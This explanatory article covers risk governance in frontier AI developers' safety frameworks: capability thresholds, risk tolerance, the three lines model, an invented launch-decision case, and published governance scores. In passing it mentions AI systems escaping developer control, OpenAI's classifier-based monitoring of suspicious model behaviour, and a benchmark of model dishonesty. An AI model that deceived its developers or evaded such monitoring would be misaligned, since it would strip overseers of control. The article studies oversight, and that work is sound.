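# Risk governance in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

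## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what is risk governance?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models of the day, sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. These risks include help with building biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Risk governance is the part of a framework that covers the roles, procedures and checks that determine who makes, challenges and verifies decisions about risk.

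### The if-then rule

Most safety frameworks center on a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, the company will have certain mitigations in place before going any further. A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk, such as blocking dangerous requests or securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

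OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

The Critical rule became relevant in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's internal evaluations suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 7 the company said it was pausing internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. The pause was still in effect when Infosecurity Magazine covered the company's August 18 update in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In early September OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold because, with the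 right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The company had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, according to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), and it initially limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users.

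Even a rule this simple leaves a lot to human judgement. Someone at OpenAI had to decide that the test results put Astra over the threshold, and someone had to decide that the new protections were good enough. Risk governance covers who makes these decisions and who can overrule them.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023, and its *Published company policies* gives the same date for version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

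Safety frameworks went from a handful of company policies to something like an industry norm in May 2024, when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more companies joined later. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Each company also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it would keep risks within them, and develop or deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could achieve that, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The sixth commitment, on governance, covers internal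 accountability and the assignment of "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but the text does not specify what those roles should be.

By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. They vary a good deal, and METR found capability thresholds in only nine of them. Six signatories had published nothing of the kind, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. (IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.)

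Developers also keep revising these documents. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.3 in May. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. But it found that these frameworks sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

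### Risk tolerance, residual risk and the two indicators

The Seoul text asks companies to keep risk below a threshold without giving them a method. The most developed proposal for one comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, who borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide risk management into four parts:

- Risk identification is the search for what could go wrong. Developers go through known risks in the literature, let testers probe the model without a fixed list of dangers, and write out step by step how a capability could end in harm.
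- Risk analysis and evaluation is where developers settle how much risk is acceptable and translate that into things they can measure.
- Risk treatment means choosing mitigations, applying them and monitoring whether they work.
- Risk governance assigns the decisions in the other three parts to particular people, and the checking of those decisions to others.

Later decisions depend on the developer's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. In civil aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one plane. Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would accept a described scenario with a numerical probability, such as a chance of at most 10% per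 year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In principle they want regulators to set the tolerance, but until that happens they ask developers to set and document it themselves.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations, and it must stay below the tolerance. Because nobody can measure it directly, Campos and colleagues use two measurable proxies, key risk indicators and key control indicators. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, most often a model's score on a test of some hazardous skill, and a capability threshold is a set value of such an indicator. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the mitigations work.

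The paper shows how these parts fit together with an example labelled as fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the model, to keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The paper's wording is "below $500M", which looks like a slip for "above".) The example covers only one route to harm, since protection against theft doesn't stop a customer from misusing the model. For that, the developer would need a second control indicator, perhaps the number of successful attempts per month to get around the model's refusals.

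The tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator fix one another. Write *k* for the model's capability score, *c* for the strength of the controls, *T* for the tolerance and *R*(*k*, *c*) for the residual risk (the notation is not in the paper). Residual risk goes up with capability and down with stronger controls, and the developer must keep

*R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*.

Choose any two of the three and the last one follows:

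- With a tolerance of 1% per year and a model at 60%, the inequality gives the weakest security that will do, which in the example is level 3.
- With the same tolerance and security stuck at level 3, it gives the most capable model that the company may have. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because few mitigations exist for the gravest risks. If a model needs controls that nobody can yet build, development has to stop.
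- With a model at 60% and security at level 3, it gives the lowest tolerance that the company can honestly claim to meet. A developer that never states a tolerance has still chosen one, through its mitigations, and outsiders have no easy way to see what it is.

The weak point is *R*. To estimate it, a developer has to break a harmful scenario into steps and ask experts how likely each step is. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to manage to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. They concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk below a given tolerance. For now, any threshold depends in good part on expert judgement, so it matters a great deal who makes that judgement and who can question it.

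### The six categories of risk governance

Campos and colleagues define risk governance as the decision-making structure for the other three parts of risk management. It determines "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". They sort its components into six categories.

- Decision-making belongs to senior managers. Each major risk has a risk owner, the named manager who answers for keeping it within tolerance; go/no-go decisions, on whether training, internal use or release of a model may proceed, follow a set protocol; and escalation passes a warning or an unresolved dispute to someone with more authority, under set triggers and deadlines.
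- Advice and challenge come from an executive risk officer, a senior executive who runs the risk process without owning any of the risks, and from a central risk function, the team that supports this officer, tracks all risks and reports on them to management and the board.
- Culture is the set of norms that shape everyday choices further down the organisation, including whether an engineer who notices a problem feels safe reporting it.
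- Board oversight puts a check on senior management from directors whose job includes the longer term, usually through an audit or risk committee.
- Audit is independent testing of whether the risk process and the mitigations work, by a unit inside the company, an outside body or both.
- Transparency means telling the public and regulators about the risks, the governance structure and any serious incidents.

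Published frameworks contain only some of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against criteria they adapted from the same scheme. The median score for risk governance was 20%.

### The three lines model

The categories list the functions that a company needs, but do not show how to keep them separate. Many industries use the three lines model, also known as the three lines of defence, for this purpose. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could adopt the model, based on the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 version.

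The first line builds the product and manages its risks. In an AI company, it ranges from the research leads and product managers in charge of individual projects to the executives responsible for research or product development. The second line provides risk expertise, and its staff help, monitor and challenge the first line. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which is outside management and gives the board an independent view of the other two. The board delegates responsibility to management and oversees internal audit, and both report to it.

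| Role | Place in the model | Relation to a go/no-go decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | First line | Answers for the risk that the decision creates |
| Senior managers who decide | First line | Make the decision |
| Executive risk officer | Second line | Challenges the decision and runs the process behind it |
| Central risk function | Second line | Supplies the analysis and tracks the risk afterwards |
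| Internal audit | Third line | Tests later whether process and controls worked |
| Board | Above the three lines | Oversees management and receives the audit reports |
| External audit | Outside the company | Gives an independent assessment of the controls |

Culture and transparency have no row because no single role holds them.

The separation exists to prevent conflicts of interest. A manager with a launch deadline has reasons to judge a mitigation sufficient, so someone who doesn't face that deadline should also review it. In practice, the first two lines can overlap. A safety team that builds a safeguard and then advises on whether it is good enough belongs to both lines and is partly assessing its own work.

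One kind of audit, the compliance review, checks whether a company followed its own framework. In the Cybench example, the company would pass if a reviewer confirmed that security level 3 was in place on the day the model reached 60%. The review may not assess whether the framework is adequate, which here means whether level 3 really keeps the risk under 1% per year.

The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI research laboratories had adopted it, although the technology companies did seem to have internal audit. He also found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, so its popularity is at best weak evidence that it works.

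### Corporate governance, regulation and technical safeguards

Corporate governance is the wider system by which directors and owners control a company, including its accounts, executive pay and strategy. Risk governance uses some of the same bodies, above all the board and its audit committee, so people easily confuse the two. They differ in whose losses count. A listed company's annual report has to describe risks to the company, such as lawsuits or lost customers, whereas Campos and colleagues want AI developers to disclose the risks that their products pose to society. A board could serve its shareholders well without ever asking about risks to society.

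"AI governance" often refers to government regulation, which imposes duties on a company from outside. Risk governance is the company's own system for making and checking decisions. The two overlap in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Similarly, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office. Still, most risk management in the field remained voluntary in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

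Technical safeguards are mitigations, which developers list separately from governance. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists risk mitigation as its fourth component and risk governance as its fifth. In OpenAI's monitoring system of August 2026, for example, classifiers flag suspicious behaviour by a model and automated investigators look into it. This system, designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, is a technical safeguard. Risk governance covers who receives the alert, whether that person may stop a training run, and who finds out if they decide not to.

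## Why are thresholds and mitigations not enough?

*Why frontier AI safety frameworks need to include risk governance*, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compares frameworks with and without governance (Robinson, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Two companies could publish identical thresholds and mitigations, but only one might name who reads the test results, who may object and who checks afterwards. At the other company, outsiders can't tell who does these things, and the staff may not know either.

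Robinson and colleagues propose a "minimum viable product" for risk governance, a software term for the simplest working version of a product. It has seven parts: risk ownership, a board sub-committee, challenge to the first line, external audit, a central risk function, an executive risk officer and risk tracking. For tracking, Campos and colleagues recommend a risk register, a central record of each risk's owner, its level before and after mitigation, the state of the mitigations and an action plan.

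Internal audit, culture and transparency are not on the list, though Campos and colleagues include all of them in their fuller scheme.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that frameworks "may" list commitments that ensure internal compliance, where this is feasible and other governance documents don't already cover it. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, gives governance more weight, treating it as one of three core areas alongside risk assessment and mitigation.

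The argument for including governance has four premises:

1. Thresholds need interpretation.
2. The people who interpret them face commercial pressure.
3. Bad news gets filtered on its way up to those who decide.
4. Separate roles and checks reduce these failures.

### Thresholds need interpretation

In practice, a capability threshold is one input to a decision rather than an automatic trigger. Koessler (2024) describes a process in which a developer compares test results with capability thresholds and, where possible, risk estimates with risk thresholds. Senior people then weigh both comparisons when they decide whether to go ahead.

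The best evidence that this weighing is hard comes from Anthropic (2026). When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company admitted that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it could not say whether they had crossed it. In biology, the main example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

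OpenAI has had to make similar judgments. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* described that coding model as very capable in cybersecurity but short of the High threshold, and said the company expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

The frameworks' wording also leaves developers room for discretion. Stelling and colleagues found subjective thresholds, promises to act "as appropriate", and uncertainty about who makes the final decision or holds a veto. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), developers often don't state explicitly what they mean by risk or why they set a threshold where they did. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) adds that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own. The International Center for Future Generations' *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*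 contrasts AI thresholds with those in mature industries such as civil nuclear power, and describes an AI threshold as a "loosely defined state or condition" that may be followed by an equally loose response.

Developers can interpret even a clear threshold in their own favor. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model crossed a threshold only if it had all the enabling capabilities required for a given threat. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that a model that helped with one important step would not trigger the mitigations. The Center was an advocacy group arguing for binding regulation, but its point follows from the wording, because whether a model has "all" the capabilities depends on how finely someone divides the threat into steps.

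Companies could leave less to interpretation by writing thresholds with a number and a named test, but this precision has limits. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, rely on quantitative benchmarks. In its 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate stayed below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This is about as precise as a threshold can be, and it shows three limits of precision.

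A threshold may be based on the wrong measure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that MASK, the benchmark xAI used for its limit, has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a powerful model pursues aims its developers never intended. A more exact limit would not have answered this complaint. xAI's newer *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated December 31, 2025, says that different behaviours matter for different dangers. Better hacking skills, for instance, raise the risk of a rogue AI but hardly change the risk of bioterrorism.

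A model can also score so close to a limit that chance decides whether it passes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports dishonesty rates between 0.46 and 0.49 for the model's two configurations, up from 0.43 for Grok 4. On a test of 1,000 questions, a rate of 0.49 would have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a measurement) of about 0.016, so the limit of 0.50 would be less than one standard error away.

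Finally, the figure may be wrong. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, and by August 17 the company had corrected several of the card's results, including the one for MASK. A company that relies on a figure to decide whether to release a model needs someone to check it before the release.

More precise thresholds would still be an improvement, and Koessler suggests that they should influence decisions more directly if estimates of AI risk become more reliable. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) identifies six measurement problems that make reliable estimates difficult. Until developers solve them, better numbers can reduce the room for judgement but not eliminate it.

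### The interpreters face commercial pressure

Campos and colleagues expect that senior managers left to themselves will put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety. They base this on experience in other industries, and it is plausible for AI companies because they compete to release models within weeks of one another.

Direct evidence is harder to find, because companies rarely explain why they skipped a step. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publicly disclosing any safety testing. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which include being open about risk assessments. The company did not reply when Fortune asked whether a safety report existed or would follow, and the first model card came out some weeks later. xAI may have been rushing, or it may not have cared about publishing, and the public record doesn't settle which.

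However, companies sometimes act cautiously despite commercial pressure, even when their rivals are close behind. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI held back parts of the Astra release for several weeks.

Still, these were fairly mild tests. Anthropic reports that it could implement its stricter safeguards at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not hold at higher capability levels, where the measures in its earlier policy might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. A company's willingness to accept a delay of a few weeks is little evidence of what it would do if a precaution meant giving up a whole generation of models. The evidence supports the premise that there is pressure to release models, but not the stronger claim that managers usually give in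 to it.

### Bad news gets filtered on its way up

The people who run the tests are usually several levels below the people who approve a launch. Campos and colleagues argue that managers at each level have incentives to perform well and to report good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs and may systematically underestimate risk. *Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs*, a research agenda posted on LessWrong, notes that the senior managers of a large company cannot know everything that happens in it, even if their staff are honest.

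Even mild filtering adds up across layers of management. Suppose, for illustration, that each manager has an 80% chance of passing on a given warning. With four managers between the tester and the chief executive, the warning has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of arriving. With two managers the chance is 64%, so a flat organisation has less of this problem. A separate route, such as a risk team that reports directly to the top and also delivers 80% of warnings, would raise the chance of the warning arriving in the four-manager case from 41% to 88%, if the two routes fail independently.

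The second route adds little if the risk team gets its information from the same managers, because both routes then fail together. To get the benefit, a company has to give the risk team its own access to the test results.

AI developers' internal reporting is mostly confidential, so it is unclear how much information they lose in this way. The premise is based largely on what is known about big organisations in general. Information can be lost even if nobody hides anything, because an honest summary can leave out the part that mattered, as in the following case.

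### An invented case: 57% against a threshold of 60%

Everything in this example is invented. A developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test of hazardous tasks. Twelve days before launch, a new model scores 57%, with a standard error of 5 points. (A test of about 98 independent tasks would give an error of that size.)

The measured score is below the threshold, but the framework is meant to respond to the model's true ability. If the error follows a normal distribution and nobody has any prior information about the model, the true score has a bell-shaped distribution centred on 57 with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is (60 − 57) / 5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the centre. The chance that the true score exceeds it is therefore

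*P*(*Z* > 0.6) ≈ 27%,

where *Z* is a standard normal variable.

More testing would help, but slowly. To bring the chance under 5% with the score still at 57%, the developer would have to cut the standard error to about 1.8 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the test would need about 7.5 times as many tasks, or roughly 740. Experts would have to write and check the additional tasks within the twelve days the developer has.

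#### The launch team alone

The product lead, who is in charge of the launch, receives the result of 57%. The framework includes a score of 60% but nothing about standard errors, so the lead concludes that the model has not reached the threshold. The weekly summary for the executives reads "below threshold on hazardous tasks". The chief executive sees a row of green boxes and approves the launch.

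Nobody lied or broke the framework as written, but the estimate of a 27% chance that the model needed stronger safeguards was lost. The chief executive never decided to accept that risk, because the question never came up.

The incentives explain why the product lead had no reason to raise it. Let *D* be the loss from a delay, *H* the expected harm from releasing a model that is over the threshold without the stronger safeguards, and *p* the chance that it is over. Someone who bears both the loss and the harm should delay when *pH* > *D*. If *p* is 27%, they should delay when *H* is more than about 3.7 times *D*. A launch team bears the whole loss from a delay, in missed targets and disappointed customers, but most of the harm falls on strangers. If the team bears only a tenth of the harm, it will delay only when *H* is more than about 37 times *D*. When *H* is between about 3.7 and 37 times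 *D*, the team will launch when it should have waited, and the decision will look reasonable to the team.

If the result had been 61% instead, the team might have suspected a faulty run and repeated the test. Repeating a test is good practice unless the team stops as soon as it gets a result it likes. If a model's true score is exactly at the 60% threshold, a single run falls below it half the time, but at least one of three independent runs does so 87.5% of the time.

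#### A risk owner, a risk officer and a board committee

The same company could instead have three defined roles and a rule, agreed months earlier, that the threshold counts as reached unless the company can be 95% confident that the true score is below it. Campos and colleagues similarly recommend tests designed to produce upper-bound estimates of a model's abilities.

The risk owner for hazardous misuse has to sign a statement on whether the threshold has been reached. The upper bound is 57 + 1.645 × 5, or about 65%, so the threshold has been reached under the rule. The owner reports this on the day of the result and asks for the stronger safeguards. The product lead can disagree but can't file the result as a pass.

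The executive risk officer has neither a launch target nor ownership of the risk. With help from the central risk function, the officer spends three days reviewing the original results, confirming that the record contains every run, and asking whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. The product lead argues that the rule is too strict and that a model that scored 57% should launch as planned. The officer objects, but the chief executive sides with the product lead.

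Under the company's procedure, a launch over the officer's objection goes to the board committee, which meets within two days. The directors ask how likely it is that the model is over the threshold, what could happen if it is, and whether that fits the risk tolerance the board approved. They don't rescore the test. With a week left before the launch date, the committee can require the company to launch with the stronger safeguards if they are ready, or to postpone if they aren't. It can also let the launch go ahead without the stronger safeguards. That might be a bad decision, but this time the directors would know about the 27% when they made it.

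| Failure | Role that closes it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to answer for calling 57% a pass | Risk owner | The owner may want the launch too |
| A summary drops the standard error or an unwelcome run | Executive risk officer, with the central risk function | They need access to the original results |
| Management overrules an objection and nobody else hears of it | Board committee | Directors depend on what reaches them |
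| The safeguards exist on paper but don't work | External audit | The audit may come after the launch |
| The test measures the wrong ability | None | Everyone relies on the same misleading score |
| The threshold is too high | None | A dangerous model can pass with room to spare |

The last two rows describe the most serious limit on what governance can do. Suppose the test consists of written questions, but the danger is that the model can coach someone through practical laboratory work. The owner will sign, the officer will check the arithmetic, and the committee will deliberate over a number that has little to do with the danger. Good procedure could even make things worse by leading people to trust the number more.

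An auditor with a wide enough mandate might notice a poor test, but only if somebody knows what a better one looks like, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that sometimes nobody does. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI risk, examines five frameworks and proposes judging them partly on how they improve understanding of the risks and allow for threats that nobody yet understands. Assigning roles does little to meet those criteria. Murray, who co-wrote the case for governance, is also one of the many contributors to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a long list of unsolved problems in the field.

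### Separate roles and checks reduce these failures

The invented case illustrates how separate roles could help, but it isn't evidence that they do, because its author decided that the officer would be diligent and the directors would listen. Schuett claims that the three lines model could help a company find and close gaps in its risk coverage, manage risks more effectively and give its board better oversight of management. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but he acknowledged that good studies of the whole model are lacking, so the evidence has to come mainly from older industries such as banking and aviation.

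Many people in AI have a lower opinion of such arrangements. The LessWrong post *how valuable are formalized frameworks for safety, risk assessment, etc* asks whether they prevent failures in other fields or are "just useful for CYA and busywork" (CYA stands for "cover your ass", or producing documents to avoid blame). The suspicion is fair, and advocates of governance share some of it. Campos and colleagues warn that risk processes can quickly become "purely performative" unless independent groups check them regularly. One way to tell whether a role is performative is to ask whether it could have changed a particular decision. In the invented case, the owner's signature could have, because the rule attached to it turned a pass into a fail. It could not have done so if it had only confirmed that the owner had reviewed the evaluation results.

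#### Would it slow companies down?

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, Ya Xu, then head of data and AI at LinkedIn, says that good risk management takes resources and expertise that not every company has. Small, fast companies may therefore object that they can't afford it. This objection is strong for a start-up that builds products on someone else's model but much weaker for a company that trains frontier models, because anyone who can pay for the training can pay for a risk officer and a few analysts.

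These roles take time as well as money. Campos and colleagues suggest doing most of the work before the final training run, when no release date is pressing. A developer can model the risks, set its tolerance and thresholds, and use smaller models to predict which mitigations it will need. Only measuring the model and searching for unexpected dangers have to wait until the model exists. In the invented case, the disagreement lasted only five days because the company had written the rule and the procedure in advance. If it had started debating standard errors twelve days before launch, it would have had to rush the debate or delay the launch.

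A cautious rule also causes false alarms, and preparation can't eliminate them. Under the 95% rule, any score above about 52% counts as reaching the threshold. A model whose true score is 55%, which is below the threshold, would trigger the rule about 74% of the time. The company would then apply safeguards or accept delays that the model didn't need. A better test would cause fewer false alarms, which gives the company a reason to pay for one. The board could also choose a looser rule, but it should do so before it knows which model will benefit.

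#### What if the chief executive appoints everyone?

The most damaging of the three objections concerns who appoints the risk owner and the risk officer. If the chief executive chooses them, sets their pay and can dismiss them, their titles may not make them any more willing to say no. Companies also sometimes choose someone from the group that builds the models. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become its Responsible Scaling Officer, replacing Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. A founder has the standing to stop a launch and understands the technology, which might not be true of a recruit from a bank. But a founder also has a large personal stake in the company's success, and Kaplan, as chief science officer, helps lead the work he is supposed to question.

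ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, recommends that different executives handle AI development and AI risk. In *The New Role of the Chief Artificial Intelligence Risk Officer*, the executive who builds AI systems and brings them to market takes the short-term view, while the risk officer takes the long-term view and reports through a different management chain. This separation helps prevent a product chief from burying the risk officer's objections, but not the chief executive if both chains end there.

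Of the seven parts in the Centre's minimum, only the board sub-committee and the external audit could be independent of the chief executive, and neither is automatically so. A founder with enough votes can replace the directors, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The protection therefore depends on details that a list of roles leaves out. The officer needs the right to go to the committee without asking the chief executive, and the committee, not the chief executive, should decide whether the officer keeps the job.

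Where a company grants neither of these, the objection is mostly right, and the officer in the invented case would probably have lost. The register would still show that the officer objected nine days before launch and that the chief executive had seen the 27% figure. A chief executive who knows that an auditor or a court could later read that record has at least one reason to hesitate.

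## How much risk governance do published frameworks contain?

Published frameworks contain fairly little risk governance, and most of it covers how a company makes decisions rather than who checks them. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025, later revised), a study by SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the twelve frameworks' governance scores range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%.

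### How the scores work

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria. They read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a model card may describe something the company did once. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, 25% means partial coverage, 50% moderate coverage and 75% substantial detail. The scale also includes 10%, 90% and 100%. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

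Governance accounts for 20 of the 65 criteria and a quarter of the overall score. Decision-making counts for 25% of the governance score. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight each count for 20%, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%.

An earlier edition of the ratings shows how the scores add up. SaferAI released it in July 2025, as reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute reproduced the figures for five companies. Advice and challenge has six items of equal weight. Anthropic scored 75% for its executive risk officer, 10% for an advisory committee, 50% for risk tracking, 25% for people who can challenge management, 50% for risk reporting and 0% for a central risk function. The average is

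(75 + 10 + 50 + 25 + 50 + 0) / 6 = 35%.

Anthropic's 35% score here had a weight of 20%, so it contributed 7 points to the company's governance score, which was then 48%. Another company could reach the same 35% with six half-described roles and no strong one, so the totals are a poor guide to what a company has in place.

Stelling and colleagues also report a "peer ceiling" for each part of risk management, which takes the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combines them using the normal weights. For advice and challenge, the ceiling is 69%. It combines the scores for Anthropic's risk officer (75%), OpenAI's advisory committee (90%) and NVIDIA's central risk teams (50%) with the best scores on the other three items.

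| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance has the highest ceiling of the areas scored, where the ceiling is the score a developer would get by adopting the best published version of each practice. For most governance practices, at least one developer has published a good version. Governance also has the widest gap between the ceiling and the top developer's score, with Anthropic scoring highest but still 26 points below the ceiling.

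### Plenty of protocols, few independent checks

The individual criteria are more informative than the totals. The medians below come from the company scores in the study's appendix.

| Provision | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 62.5% | 75% (six companies) |
| Escalation procedures | 25% | 75% (NVIDIA) |
| Risk reporting to senior management and the board | 25% | 75% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
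| Named risk owners | 10% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| People who can challenge management | 10% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| External audit | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 90% (G42) |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Central risk function | 0% | 50% (NVIDIA) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Board risk committee | 0% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |

Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% on go/no-go protocols. Nine score 0% on a management risk committee, eight on an executive risk officer and seven on internal audit. The frameworks describe the first line of the three lines model reasonably well but often leave out the second and third.

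Some of the higher scores reflect limited provisions. Microsoft scores highest on internal audit because it places its framework under the company's general governance procedures, which include independent internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff followed the procedure. NVIDIA scores 50% for a central risk function because it mentions "teams tasked with risk management", but it doesn't specify their exact roles. Anthropic has the only well-documented executive risk officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this person belongs to the first line or the second.

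The companies differ most on whether employees can safely report problems. Anthropic and G42 score 90% on this criterion, and Microsoft and xAI score 75%, while six companies score 0%. Anthropic, for example, promises anonymous reporting of breaches, protection from retaliation, and a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board.

### "May" and "as appropriate"

Many of the commitments in the frameworks leave the company free not to act. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development. No company scores above 50% on the criterion for halting development when the required safeguards can't be achieved. Four companies score 50%, including xAI, which "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Executives usually make the final decision, so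 they interpret the phrases that are supposed to constrain them.

Several companies also tie their standards to what others do. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Google DeepMind compared dangerous capabilities with those of widely available models. The version of Anthropic's framework that the study scored allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. If one company relaxes its standards, the baseline for the others may drop too. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

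Whether this much discretion is a fault depends on the framework's purpose. Loose wording is sensible if the framework is meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks, since rigid commitments made too early can distort risk assessment. But it is a serious problem if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to its promises, because a company that says it "may" do something doesn't break a commitment by not doing it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn.

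Their scoring penalises discretionary language, although they accept that external audits can provide accountability without firm public promises. Focusing on accountability is more useful, because a company cannot remove discretion altogether but can let someone independent see how its executives use it. The frameworks mostly give executives discretion without saying who would independently check how they use it.

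### Could companies simply copy one another?

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies may be able to adopt existing practices for risk governance but may have to develop new methods for risk analysis. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but nobody yet has a mature method for estimating the risk from a frontier model.

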